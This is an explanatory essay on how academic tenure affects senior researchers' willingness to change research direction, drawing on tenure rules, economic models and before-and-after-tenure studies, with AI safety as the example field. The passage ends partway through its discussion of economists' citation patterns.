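# Academic tenure and senior researchers' willingness to change research direction, with the case of AI safety

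## Academic tenure and changes of research direction

Academic tenure is a permanent university post that a professor can lose only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. It is usually defended as a protection for academic freedom. Another old argument is that people who cannot easily lose their jobs can risk leaving a line of work that is no longer productive to try something that may fail. Whether they do so matters to any new field that needs experienced researchers from older ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is such a field, and most tenured researchers have stayed out of it.

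### How tenure works

A professor in the United States usually starts on the tenure track, a fixed probationary period that often lasts about six years. The university then reviews the professor's record and either grants tenure or ends the employment, so people call the decision "up or out". In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed more than 12,000 US faculty through this decision. In their view, few labour contracts are as distinctive or consequential as tenure.

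The rules go back to the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on. Hundreds of colleges and universities copied it into their own policies, often word for word, according to *Academic Tenure and Academic Freedom* (1990). The statement caps probation at seven years and requires a year's notice for anyone the university will not keep. The tenure decision therefore has to come by the end of the sixth year, and a professor who is denied tenure has the seventh year to look for another job.

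After probation, only "adequate cause", retirement for age or a genuine financial emergency should end the appointment. A professor who disputes the charges should get them in writing and have a hearing. Dismissals for cause are unusual enough to make headlines. When Harvard revoked the tenure of the business professor Francesca Gino in 2025, after accusations of data fabrication that she denies, Carapezza (2025) covered it under the headline *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that a federal judge upheld the university's power to revoke tenure under a rule on "grave misconduct or neglect of duty".

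Under the 1940 text, tenure is meant to provide freedom of teaching, research and activity outside the university, and enough economic security "to make the profession attractive to men and women of ability". The text does not mention risky research. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) gives a different reason for the economic security, saying it was there from the start so that scholars could take on riskier projects. Many defenders of tenure may have believed this, but in the 1940 text the purpose of security is to attract able people. The claim that security encourages riskier research therefore has to be supported by economic reasoning and evidence.

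The same document also gives professors on probation all the academic freedom of their senior colleagues, so on paper an assistant professor can already choose any question. But a university can let a professor go before tenure because five years on an unfashionable problem produced too little, whereas after tenure it would have to show cause.

Permanent posts in Europe often work differently from American tenure. The encyclopedia article *Academic Freedom and Tenure* contrasts German professors, whom the law protected as civil servants, with American ones, who had to rely on bodies such as the AAUP. A German professor has traditionally become permanent on appointment to a chair, with no up-or-out review by the same employer some years later. Job security can therefore exist without a tenure track, although in the United States the two nearly always go together.

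Only a minority of US faculty have that package. According to the AAUP's *Data Snapshot*, which uses federal figures for teaching staff outside medicine, about 23 percent of faculty held full-time tenured posts in fall 2023, down from about 39 percent in 1987. Including the tenure track, the share fell from about 53 percent to about 32 percent. The number of tenured posts grew by about 6 percent between 2002 and 2023, but full-time posts outside the tenure system grew by about 65 percent. The AAUP's *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession Now Available*, which announced its findings for 2025–26, still used the 2023 count.

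These shares look low partly because nearly half of all faculty work part time. Among full-time faculty in 2024–25, 60 percent at public institutions and 56 percent at private ones were tenured or on the tenure track, according to *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026) from the National Education Association, a teachers' union. At large research universities, the share is about half when full-time and part-time faculty are counted together, according to the AAUP.

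### What tenure secures and what it leaves open

CommonWealth Beacon's *SJC justices raise concerns about Tufts tenure tinkering* reports that Scott Kafker, a justice of the highest court in Massachusetts, called tenure a "trifecta" of continuous employment, sufficient economic security and academic freedom. Kafker added that "there are limits to that too", and the case before the court was about those limits.

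Eight tenured scientists at Tufts University's medical school sued over rules the school adopted between 2016 and 2019. The rules required them to cover half their salaries with outside research money. Those who fell short faced lower pay and shorter hours, and the amount of laboratory space they kept depended on a separate test of grant income. The school cut the salary of Henry Wortis, tenured since 1976, from $190,176 a year to $97,047 and moved him from full time to half time.

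Kafker (2024), in *Henry H. Wortis & others vs. Trustees of Tufts College*, wrote for the court that economic security was a binding part of the tenure contract, since a permanent job whose salary the employer could cut at will would be worth little. How much security the contract promised was unclear, and the court wanted more evidence on that. On the laboratories the professors simply lost, because nothing in their tenure documents guaranteed them space. They later won on pay. The Tufts Daily reported an order for nearly $4 million in damages, and TaxProf Blog's *This round to the profs, BUT??* (2026) noted the victory with a warning that tenure remains at risk nationwide. (Several states have also passed laws that weaken it.)

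Tenure does not always guarantee a full salary, though most people would take the salary to be the core of its promise. Medical schools are an extreme case, since the great majority tie part of their scientists' pay to results such as grant income. A tenured mathematician who needs little beyond an office and a library is much closer to the ideal of being free to work on anything.

Tenure provides a salary, but research in most sciences also takes grants, time and the respect of colleagues, which tenure does not provide. Without grants, a professor may be unable to pay doctoral students or buy computing time. Tenured professors also still have other work to do, since the 1940 Statement makes freedom in research subject to "the adequate performance of their other academic duties". Colleagues' respect for the new work matters because they referee papers and grant applications and advise students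 on whose group to join. Tripodi and colleagues list grant money, prizes and the respect of peers among the things that may keep professors working hard once their jobs are safe, but the same rewards could also keep professors in their current research direction.

The term *switching cost* covers everything a researcher loses by changing direction: usable expertise, output, funding, students and standing. Tenure removes one possible consequence of those losses, unemployment, but not the losses themselves. How much tenure should matter to someone considering a change therefore depends on whether fear of losing the job was the main obstacle.

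### Three sizes of change

"Changing direction" can mean very different things, and tenure bears on them differently.

The smallest change of direction is adding a topic. Tripodi and colleagues illustrate it with the publication record of one professor, who dropped one topic around the time of tenure, continued another and started a third afterwards. A professor who adds a topic keeps the old work, with its grants and students, and loses only a few papers' worth of effort if the new topic fails.

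Moving the main research programme is a bigger step. A professor of computer vision might let the vision projects run out, apply for grants only in AI safety and take new students only for that. Nearly all the difficulty of switching comes at this step, and the group will probably publish little for a few years while it learns the new subject. If job security helps with any step, it should help most with this one, because an assistant professor who published little just before the tenure decision might well lose their job.

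The same professor could also leave the university to work on the new subject, for example by joining a safety team at an AI company. Tenure discourages this move, because a professor who resigns gives it up, and the more they value it, the more they lose by leaving. An untenured researcher has less to lose. A leave of absence reduces the deterrent for a while, since the professor can come back. Job security could therefore make professors more willing to change subject but less willing to change employer, and a study that combined the two kinds of change might find no effect.

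Changes of research direction can be sorted by size, or by whether the work is new to the researcher or to science. A physicist who takes up a crowded area of machine learning is working on a topic that is new to them but already familiar to others. Researchers can also produce work that is new to science without leaving their own field, by combining earlier work in a way that hardly anyone has tried.

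Tripodi and colleagues measure whether research is new to the professor separately from whether it is new to science as a whole. To find topics new to a professor, they link any two of the professor's papers that share references, use an algorithm to group the linked papers into clusters, and look for clusters that appear only after tenure. To measure novelty for science, they score how unusual each paper's combinations of references are.

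The distinction is easy to miss in the case of AI safety, which already has its own literature, methods and disputes. Work in the field may be new to someone who joins today without being especially novel by the second measure. A finding that professors write more novel papers after tenure would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that tenure helps them move into an established field.

### AI safety and its need for established academics

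AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which aims to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, working out what goes on inside them, and limiting the damage a misbehaving system could do. Researchers disagree about the field's boundaries, such as whether it includes research on fooling image classifiers with small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Any count of researchers who have moved into AI safety therefore depends on the definition used, and a broad definition can include professors whose work has not changed.

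Much AI safety research happens in companies and nonprofit organisations, where nobody has tenure, so a young field can grow without many professors. The field still has reason to want established academics (researchers with a faculty post and a recognised line of work, tenured or not), because they provide things that are hard to get elsewhere. They supervise doctoral students, and a student who wants to write a thesis on alignment needs a qualified and willing supervisor. They also design courses, which is how most undergraduates find out that a subject exists.

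Senior faculty also have a large say in whom a department hires and who gets tenure, and a department with nobody who knows the new field may struggle to tell a strong candidate from a weak one. Senior researchers can also give a new field credibility, since colleagues who would ignore a newcomer may at least read a paper by someone with a long record in mainstream AI. This credibility comes from reputation rather than tenure, so a famous scientist at a company could provide it too.

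### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose a survey found that tenured computer scientists were twice as likely as untenured ones to work on AI safety. Either of two other differences between the groups could produce the whole gap, even if tenure had no effect on anyone's choices. Tenured professors are older, so they have had more years in which to get bored with their first subject. They are also better known, so students and funders may follow them into a new area when they would not follow a beginner.

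Tenured researchers also had to pass a test to get tenure. The Tufts tenure letters described in Kafker's opinion show what such a test can reward. One professor's letter cited a "consistent record of grant support"; another's praised the ability to publish innovative studies and win funding in a competitive area. People chosen on those grounds would probably find it easier than most to raise money for a new subject, with or without tenure. This is the problem of *selection*: two groups can differ because of who enters them, even if being in the group has no effect.

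Selection can mask a real effect of tenure as well as create a false one. If the tenure track favours people who build a name in one line of work and stick to it, those who get tenure will be less inclined to change direction than those who failed or never applied. Job security might then make each of them more willing to change than they would otherwise have been, while tenured professors as a group still seemed less willing than everyone else. A survey that found tenured people less interested in AI safety would therefore not prove that tenure discourages researchers from moving into the field.

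One remedy is to follow the same people over time and compare each professor before and after tenure. This removes the effect of stable differences in talent and temperament, but not the effect of age, because everybody is older after tenure than before it. To separate tenure from ageing in their study of publication rates, Tripodi and colleagues compare professors who got tenure anywhere from 6 to 14 years after the doctorate. If publication rates change around tenure however long after the doctorate it comes, ageing alone is a poor explanation. They also compare tenure-line faculty with graduates of similar programmes who went to Europe or to government laboratories. They still call their findings correlational, because the people who enter the US tenure track are a selected sample and real experiments with tenure are hard to arrange.

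In AI safety, the effect of tenure is also hard to separate from the growth of the field, which was tiny when many of today's senior professors got tenure. Someone who got tenure in 2012 and wrote a first safety paper in 2023 did change direction after tenure, but the subject also became far more prominent in those years, and colleagues without tenure saw that too.

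## What economic models of tenure predict

Economists who write about tenure have mostly tried to explain why universities grant it, not how professors use it. Few of their models include a choice between research topics, so readers usually have to infer the implications for research direction from the models' assumptions, and those implications conflict.

### Tolerance for early failure

The model closest to this question is about innovation in general. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how an employer should pay someone whose work may fail because it is new. In each of two periods, the worker can use a method with a known chance of success (exploitation), try a new method whose chance of success nobody knows (exploration), or shirk. The employer sees whether the work succeeded but not which option the worker chose.

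In the model without an employer, a worker chooses between a known method and a new one in each of two periods. The known method succeeds with probability p. The new one has a lower expected probability of success, q, but a success would raise that expectation to r, which is above p. A worker who tries the new method first, keeps it after a success and returns to the known method after a failure can expect q + qr + (1 − q)p successes. Using the known method twice gives 2p. The new method is worth trying when q is at least p / (1 + r − p). If p is 0.5 and r is 0.8, that threshold is about 0.385, so the worker should accept a lower chance of success in the first period to learn whether the new method is better. With more periods left, the worker can use that information for longer and should accept a bigger early loss.

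Ordinary performance pay discourages people from trying new methods because it rewards success and punishes failure, and the known method fails less often. In Manso's model, the cheapest contract that gets people to explore pays nothing for early success alone but pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract even pays for early failure, because an early failure is better evidence that someone tried the method than two successes would be.

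Manso argues that tenure makes researchers willing to explore directions that will probably fail but could lead to a breakthrough, because they know they will keep their jobs. An earlier summary of his work, *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), groups tenure with debtor-friendly bankruptcy laws and golden parachutes, which also protect people after a failure.

The formal results on dismissal are less favourable to tenure than those remarks suggest. The threat of dismissal deters shirking, but it also pushes people towards the known method, and which effect is stronger depends on how much effort each method takes. If the new method takes much more work than the known one, people are mainly tempted to stick with the known one, and the employer does best by promising to keep people it would later prefer to fire. Otherwise they are mainly tempted to do nothing, and the threat of dismissal makes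 it cheaper for the employer to induce exploration. Established professors are probably in the first case, since they would have to learn the new subject, while someone who has just written a doctorate on it may be in the second.

Tenure also provides only half of the contract that Manso recommends. It protects people after failure, but the reward for long-run success has to come from elsewhere, such as prizes or offers from other universities. This matters because Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation*, compared pay schemes in a laboratory experiment and found that tolerance for early failure combined with rewards for later success led to more innovation than a fixed wage did. A tenured salary that stays the same whatever the professor discovers is closer to the fixed wage. (Manso and two co-authors have also tested the idea on biomedical research grants.)

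In *Faculty Privilege*, Masten (2024) objects more broadly that companies also need innovation, but hardly any of them grant tenure to encourage it. Manso mentions business research departments that do, but Masten knows of none. The mechanism may still work, but the objection makes it doubtful that universities adopted tenure to encourage innovation.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real field. A professor has a known line of work that produces a success, say an important paper, in half of all years. A new line is good with probability 0.3, in which case it succeeds in 80 percent of years, and bad with probability 0.7, in which case it succeeds in 10 percent. One trial year is enough to find out which. (Manso's workers learn less, since they see only a success or a failure.)

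In the trial year the professor can expect 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 successes, which is 0.19 fewer than the known line would give. After that they stay with the new line if it is good and go back if it is bad, which gives an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 successes a year. With N further secure years, they can expect 0.31 + 0.59N successes if they try the new line and 0.5 + 0.5N if they don't. Each later year makes up 0.09 of the initial shortfall, so trying the new line gives a higher expected total if N is at least 3.

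Suppose instead that a failure in the first year means dismissal, and that a dismissed professor produces nothing more. The new line is good and succeeds in its first year with probability 0.24. With probability 0.07 it is bad but succeeds that year by luck, and the professor then returns to the known line. Each later year is therefore worth 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.227 on average. A professor who stays with the known line keeps their job after the first year with probability 0.5, so each later year is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Including the first year and N later years, the total is 0.31 + 0.227N for trying the new line and 0.5 + 0.25N for staying with the known one. Staying is better for a career of any length, and its advantage grows with each additional year.

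A senior expert is better at the known line. If it succeeds in 60 percent of years, the trial year costs more and a good new line is less of an improvement, so a secure professor needs five further years instead of three. The threshold then climbs quickly:

| Success rate of the known line | Loss in the trial year | Average gain in each later year | Secure years needed after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
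| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 14 |

At 0.8 no career is long enough, because the new line can at best match the old one.

Cater, Lew and Pivato, in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, put the tenure decision six or seven years into a career of 35 years or more, which leaves at least 28 years. With that much time left, almost every newly tenured professor should try a new line of research, based on the numbers in the first two rows. If most don't, fear of dismissal is unlikely to be the reason. Their known line may be very good, or they may think the new one is unpromising. (If the new line's chance of being good is 0.1 instead of 0.3, a professor in the first row needs 12 years left for a trial to be worthwhile.) In practice, a trial may also take several years, and its switching costs can only be known by measuring them.

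Dismissal after one bad year is harsher than the tenure track, where universities usually guarantee a few years of employment, as Manso notes. If an assistant professor needs at least four successful years out of six to get tenure, staying with the known line, which has a 0.5 chance of success each year, gives a 34 percent chance of tenure. Trying the new line in the first year, and then following whichever line is better, raises this to 42 percent, because a demanding standard favours taking risks. If two successful years are enough, the trial lowers the chance slightly, from 89 to 88 percent. The worst time for a trial is the sixth year, just before the review, when someone who needs one more success has a 50 percent chance with the known line and 31 percent with the new one. Junior researchers may therefore do well to explore early and then stop, and some of the new topics that appear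 after tenure could be ideas they had put off.

These sums include only the professor's own successes. Manso points out that a team should accept larger early losses from one of its members, since everyone can use what that member learns. By the same reasoning, more people may need to try a new field than would choose to for their own benefit, even if they all had secure jobs.

### Security for specialists

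In the example, expertise in the known line raises the threshold, and some economists think universities grant tenure to encourage that expertise. On Masten's reading, McPherson and Winston (1983), in *The economics of academic tenure*, saw tenure as a commitment that academic research needs because it is so specialised. Someone who spends ten years mastering a small corner of a subject takes a large risk, since that corner may prove unproductive. A promise of lasting employment makes the risk easier to accept.

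Siow (1998), in *Tenure and Other Unusual Personnel Practices in Academia*, added that a university would not want to pay a professor in advance for specialising, because the professor could take the money and leave. Masten finds this unconvincing because a specialist's knowledge is usually worth as much at other universities, so the professor can take it elsewhere and no single employer has to pay for it in advance. Masten allows that suitable openings at comparable universities may be scarce in a very narrow subfield.

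If McPherson and Winston are right, tenure could make researchers less likely to change direction without making them more timid. The prospect of security encourages them to specialize deeply, and by the time they have tenure they are so good at their specialty that few alternatives can compete with it. In the table, they have moved from the first row to the second or third. This applies only while the specialty stays productive. If it stops yielding results, a tenured specialist has the security either to retrain or to carry on as before, and the theory does not determine which they will do.

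Masten's own explanation of tenure is about teaching and administration, but it also applies to changes of research direction. A professor's value to other universities depends on their accumulated research. A few years spent on other duties reduce the outside offers they can expect for the rest of their career, so they will agree to those duties only if they trust the university to honor its commitments later. Spending three years learning a new field and publishing little would have a similar effect. The professor would get fewer outside offers and depend more on their current employer, and job security would be worth the most to them in those years.

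### Reputation and earlier mistakes

Tenure protects a researcher's job but not their reputation. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project and wants to look like a fast learner. Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, explains that observers cannot see how good the manager's information is, so they judge it by how much the decisions change. Early on, a big change suggests good information, so managers exaggerate their changes. Later, a big change suggests that the previous decisions were wrong, so managers change too little, even when they have learned that they should change more.

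If professors behave like these managers, junior researchers will make bold departures and senior ones will stay with a line of work for too long. Tenure would not prevent this, because they fear looking incompetent, not losing their jobs. A senior company scientist without tenure should be just as reluctant to change direction as a tenured professor of the same age and standing.

Senior researchers' reluctance to change direction should depend on what the change would reveal about their earlier work. Adding a topic implies nothing bad about the old one, whereas closing down the main research programme can look like an admission that years of work led nowhere. This suggests that a researcher who had publicly dismissed AI safety would find it harder to move into the field than one who had never commented on it. The move would also be easier for someone who could say that AI systems had changed,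 since that explanation doesn't imply they were wrong before.

Li shows that the prediction can easily reverse. In Li's model, an expert gives an early report and then a final one. Able experts start out better informed than mediocre ones, and if they also improve faster, a change of mind can be a sign of ability. Mediocre experts defend their first report because being right both times brings the greatest reward, and they are willing to take the risk. Li expects people to value changes of mind most where accuracy matters greatly, as in wars or major economic reforms. Whether a change of field damages a professor's standing therefore depends on how colleagues interpret it, which cannot be predicted from theory alone.

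An older model by Holmström and Ricart i Costa, which Rasmusen (1992) summarises, combines security and reputation. At first nobody, including the employee, knows how able the employee is, and each project reveals something about it. If pay follows estimated ability, employees turn down too many projects for fear of what they might reveal. If pay cannot fall, they take on too many, and the employer has to ration the money. A tenured salary is roughly pay that cannot fall, despite cases like the one at Tufts, so the model supports the claim that tenure encourages people to try things. In most sciences, though, grant committees ration the money rather than employers.

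### Less effort, or less research

*Moral hazard* is the tendency of people to take less care, or work less hard, when someone else bears the cost. Applied to tenure, it predicts that professors who cannot easily lose their jobs will do less. Cater and colleagues note that legal scholars who reviewed American case law cite no case of a university dismissing a tenured professor mainly for low research output. They also quote a 1989 survey from Siow, in which 36.4 percent of tenured faculty at institutions without doctoral programmes had published nothing for two years and had no research under way, compared with 4.7 percent at doctoral institutions. Few tenured professors at the institutions that train new researchers had therefore stopped research completely, although the survey would not detect those who had only slowed down.

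Moral hazard seems to predict fewer changes of direction as well as fewer papers, because a professor who wants an easier life will probably not learn a new subject. But Manso allows for people who dislike monotonous work or enjoy learning new methods, and they find continuing their old research more tedious than starting something new. A bored professor who no longer needs to keep producing might change subject in order to do less of the old work.

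In Siow's account, research productivity falls with age until it makes sense for some professors to do less research and teach more, and tenure encourages them to do so. This changes how they divide their time, not what they study, and would leave them less time to learn a new field. Cater and colleagues object that universities give older faculty sabbaticals, research grants and lighter teaching loads, which would be odd if universities wanted them to give up research.

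Their own model explains the decline differently. Students want to study with accomplished researchers, so each research success brings in tuition for as long as its author stays at the university. A success late in a career brings in tuition for fewer years, so the university does best with contracts under which research effort falls with age. Newcomers have no past successes to attract students, so the university sets a high standard for keeping them. Once they meet it, they face no further standard, because firing them would lose the tuition their record still attracts.

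If this is right, effort would fall because researchers have less of their careers left, so a fall in output after tenure does not show that tenure made them lazy. A shorter remaining career also discourages changes of direction, since it reduces N in the worked example.

### Hiring instead of changing

A department can change direction by hiring, even if none of its current members change theirs. Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, argued that tenure exists so that professors will hire well. Only the professors already in a department know the subject well enough to pick the best candidates. If the university could replace them with the people they pick, they would have reason to pick weak ones. With tenure, they can hire people better than themselves without risking their own jobs. The argument also fits universities' practice of closing whole departments to cut budgets, presumably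 because professors who expected the university to keep only the best members would again prefer weak colleagues.

Carmichael's model does not include choice of research topic. As Cater and colleagues describe it, research output depends only on ability, not effort, and expected output stays the same throughout a career. The model bears on research direction only indirectly, by suggesting that professors whose jobs are secured by tenure are freer to hire someone whose subject may make their own look dated. They might still resist, because a new colleague competes with them for students and laboratory space. If incumbents judge candidates best in their own specialties, they may also be poor judges of a field that none of them works in.

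*Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered* (2010) raises the objection that administrators could ask experts at other universities, in government or in industry, as tenure committees already do when they seek outside opinions. Outside experts may be better judges of a field that is new to the department.

The history fits Carmichael's argument only loosely. Masten cites a 1955 survey of 80 mostly private colleges that found tenure to be "virtually universal". Yet in 1970, administrators had sole authority over appointments, promotions and dismissals at two-thirds to three-quarters of the institutions that answered an AAUP survey. Many of these administrators consulted the faculty, which may be enough for the argument to apply. By 2001, professors held authority over appointments, alone or jointly with administrators, at just under 70 percent of institutions. Masten estimates that faculty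 control over personnel decisions raised research output at the institutions that had adopted it by 1970 and would have lowered it at the others. For 2001, Masten found no such effect. These estimates don't measure the effect of tenure itself.

### Data that would tell the models apart

Theory therefore gives no single prediction about how tenure affects research direction. Several mechanisms could also operate in the same person, with growing expertise offsetting a greater willingness to take risks. But most of the models differ in what they predict researchers will do and when.

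| Mechanism | Expected pattern | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for failure | More topics new to the researcher soon after tenure, with more failures and more big successes | Topics and citations of the same people before and after tenure, at different ages |
| Protection of specialists | Deeper, narrower work, and less change while the specialty stays productive | Range of topics under secure and insecure contracts; responses when a specialty declines |
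| Fear of exposing mistakes | Less change with seniority, whatever the contract; new topics added more readily than old ones dropped | Senior researchers with and without tenure; their earlier public positions |
| Moral hazard | Less work of every kind after tenure, with no rise in new topics to make up for it | Hours worked as well as papers |
| A move towards teaching | Less research but about as much work overall | Hours spent on teaching and research |
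| Safe hiring | Stronger hires where incumbents have tenure, perhaps including people from new fields | Hiring records, and the later work of those hired and those turned down |

Age complicates most of these comparisons. A 60-year-old professor has more expertise than a 40-year-old, more of a reputation to protect and fewer years left to benefit from trying a new research direction, all of which favours keeping the current one whatever the contract. The most useful comparisons are therefore between people of similar age and standing who have different contracts.

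Publication records also miss many attempts at new subjects. A professor who spends a year on a new subject and gives up may publish nothing about it, so that year looks the same in the records as a year of little work. Rejected grant applications, abandoned student projects and professors' time diaries would help distinguish the two.

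## Studies of professors before and after tenure

Two large studies, one across 15 disciplines and one in economics and finance, compare the years before and after each professor got tenure. Their results on new research directions look contradictory, mostly because they use very different definitions of "new".

### Output before and after tenure

Tripodi and colleagues started from staff lists of 314,141 tenured and tenure-track faculty at US universities that grant doctorates, covering 2011 to 2020. They treated a change of title from assistant to associate professor from one year to the next as the award of tenure. They kept people promoted between 2012 and 2015, to have five years of publications on each side of tenure and avoid the disruption of the pandemic. They left out the humanities, where books often count for more than articles, and particle physics, where the numbers of papers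 and co-authors are unlike those in other fields. That left 12,611 people.

On average, these professors published more each year on the tenure track, peaked in the year before tenure and then stayed close to that level. But output fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, while it held up in the other ten disciplines, which include computer science and rely more on laboratories, large teams and grants. Tripodi suggested in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* that teams and steady funding may keep laboratory scientists productive.

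Individual professors varied a lot. Hardly anyone stopped publishing after tenure, and many published more than twice as much as before. The differences between researchers narrowed until the year before tenure and then widened again, as one would expect if people prepare for the same review and then work as they choose.

The change in output came at tenure whether a professor got it 6 or 14 years after the doctorate. Average output changed smoothly in the comparison groups, which included the graduates who went to Europe or to government agencies, similar graduates who had no tenure by the end of the period, and staff outside the tenure system at two large universities.

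This is good evidence that the tenure timetable affects how much people publish and when. It is a little weaker than it looks, because people who never face a tenure decision have no tenure year around which to align their careers for comparison. Researchers in Europe also get permanent posts at some point, and if those dates are scattered, averaging over many careers would smooth out any jump. The comparisons also cover only output and citations, so there is no comparison group for new topics and novelty, which matter more here.

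### Topics new to the researcher

Tripodi and colleagues group each professor's papers into topics by their shared references. They call a topic new if all its papers came out after tenure, abandoned if they all came out before, and continued if it has papers from both periods. A paper that shares no references with the professor's other papers is not assigned to a topic.

In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic, about one-third abandoned at least one old topic, and nearly all continued at least one. The number of papers on old topics fell after tenure in every discipline. Total output held up in the laboratory fields, so papers on new topics made up the difference there. Some of those topics may have come from new doctoral students whose papers also carry the professor's name.

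The main problem with the two-thirds figure is that it has no comparison group. If any 11-year stretch of a career is split in two, some topics will begin in the second part. To test whether tenure matters, researchers would have to repeat the count around an arbitrary date for another group, such as government scientists or professors who got tenure ten years earlier. If two-thirds of that group also took up new topics, tenure would not explain any of the figure. The method may also count too many topics as new, because papers written eight years apart on the same question often cite different literature.

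The finding that almost nobody switches completely is also weak evidence about how many professors moved their main research programme, because one late paper on an old topic is enough for that topic to count as "continued". Papers can take years to appear, so a professor who stopped all earlier work on the day of the tenure decision would probably still have a few papers awaiting publication and would count as having carried on. A better measure would be the share of each professor's papers on new topics in the fifth year after tenure.

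The topic analysis also covers only professors with at least five papers before tenure and five after, because the algorithm needs enough papers to find clusters. That leaves 8,963 professors, or 71 percent of the sample. The excluded 29 percent may include professors who published little after tenure because they were learning a new subject, and those professors could be the ones who changed direction most.

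### Novelty and hit papers

Tripodi and colleagues measure a paper's novelty for science as a whole by looking at every pair of journals in its reference list. They compare how often each pair occurs across science with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. A paper counts as novel if roughly a tenth or more of its pairs are rarer than expected by chance.

As a check, they use another measure that allows for differences between years and subfields. The commonness of a pair of journals *i* and *j* is

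C = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j)

where N is the number of all pairs in that subfield and year, N_ij the number of times this pair occurs, and N_i and N_j the numbers of pairs that include each journal. Suppose one journal appears in 2,000 of a million pairs and another in 3,000. Chance alone would bring them together about six times, so if they occur together three times, C is 0.5. Each paper's score is the commonness at the 10th percentile of its pairs, and the 10 percent of papers with the lowest commonness count as novel.

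Novelty rises after tenure on both measures, and a professor's most novel paper in the 11 years tends to come after tenure. But the rise is small. When each professor is compared with themselves within a subfield, a paper written after tenure is 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. The difference is 0.7 points when papers in the same journal are compared, so more than half of the rise seems to come from publishing in different journals. With about 400,000 papers, even differences of this size are statistically clear.

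The rise in novelty is also gradual, and Tripodi and colleagues see "no obvious sharp break at tenure". Their best argument that tenure affects output is that the change comes at tenure whatever the professor's age. They cannot make the same argument about novelty, which may simply increase with career age. Tenure could still have an effect, since projects take years and even a sudden change of attitude would take time to appear in publications. The data are consistent with both explanations.

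But hit papers, defined here as the 5 percent most cited in their subfield and year, fall after tenure, both in number and as a share of all papers. Professors also tend to publish their most cited paper before tenure. The same is true of papers on which the professor is the last author, usually the head of the group, so help from a former supervisor is not the reason. Among scientists in general, the most cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their publications. Tripodi told Kellogg Insight that citations are "an imperfect proxy" for quality, though a standard one.

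Selection could produce much of this fall. Everyone in the sample passed a tenure review, and a hit paper helps with that. Suppose half of all assistant professors get a hit by luck and universities keep only those. Every tenured professor then has a hit from before tenure, and only half will have another in the next five years, although nobody has changed how they work. Selection could also raise novelty after tenure. If tenure committees are wary of unusual work, the people they approve will have produced less novel work than average before the decision, and their work will move back towards the average afterwards.

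Tripodi and colleagues also compared papers on new and old topics for the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic. After tenure, papers on new topics were more novel and more often hits than papers that continued old ones. Papers written on the old topics before tenure did best of all. This is consistent with professors changing topics as their old ones become less fruitful. But a new topic counts only if it produced at least two linked papers. The comparison therefore leaves out attempts that led nowhere but includes weak papers on old topics, which biases it in favor of new topics.

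### Economists after tenure

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, asked whether economists take bigger risks once they have tenure. They listed 2,763 people who had worked in a top-50 US economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014, and worked out when each got tenure from CVs, archived web pages and by asking colleagues. Their main sample is the 980 people they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after, which is twice as many years after tenure as Tripodi and colleagues observe.

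According to the study's *Online Appendix*, some departments grant tenure a few years after promotion to associate professor, and some only to full professors. Tripodi and colleagues will therefore have dated tenure too early for some people. But they found the same turning point in output using two universities' personnel records, which state tenure directly.

Brogaard and colleagues call a paper a "home run" if, by 2014, it was among the most cited 10 percent of economics and finance papers published in the same year as it was. They divide credit for each paper equally among its authors. The numbers of papers and home runs both peaked around the year of tenure and then fell for a decade. The last column below combines the two declines.

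| Papers per economist per year | First two years after tenure | Next eight years | Whole decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in 51 leading journals | −30% | −15% | about −40% |
| Home runs (top 10%) | −30% | −35% | about −55% |
| Top 5% | −29% | −32% | about −52% |

The chance that a paper was a home run fell from 20 percent in the tenure year to 15 percent ten years later. Papers in the bottom 10 percent by citations ("bombs") became 35 percent more frequent between the second and tenth year.

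The early drop probably reflects timing more than motivation. Universities grant tenure after a run of success, and candidates try to publish before the deadline, so some decline is bound to follow. The next eight years are more informative, because by then the economists had already published the papers that earned them tenure. The later declines were the same size for economists who began at ten of the most prestigious universities. They were also the same size among papers that had at least ten years to attract citations, so slow recognition of original work is an unlikely explanation.

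### Greater risk or lower quality

Publishing fewer home runs after tenure does not necessarily mean that economists took less risk. Brogaard and colleagues write that a failed attempt at something innovative "looks a lot like shirking". In Manso's model of innovation, a new method is more likely to fail at first than the known one. If tenure pushed economists towards risky work, they could therefore publish fewer papers and fewer home runs, at least for a while, and they did publish fewer of both.

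The number of hits cannot settle this, but the whole distribution of citations can narrow it down:

| Change after tenure | Share of hits | Share of barely cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| More risk, same average quality | Rises | Rises |
| Less risk, same average quality | Falls | Falls |
| Lower average quality, same risk | Falls | Rises |
| Less time, so the weakest projects go | Rises | Falls |
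| Found among economists | Falls | Rises |

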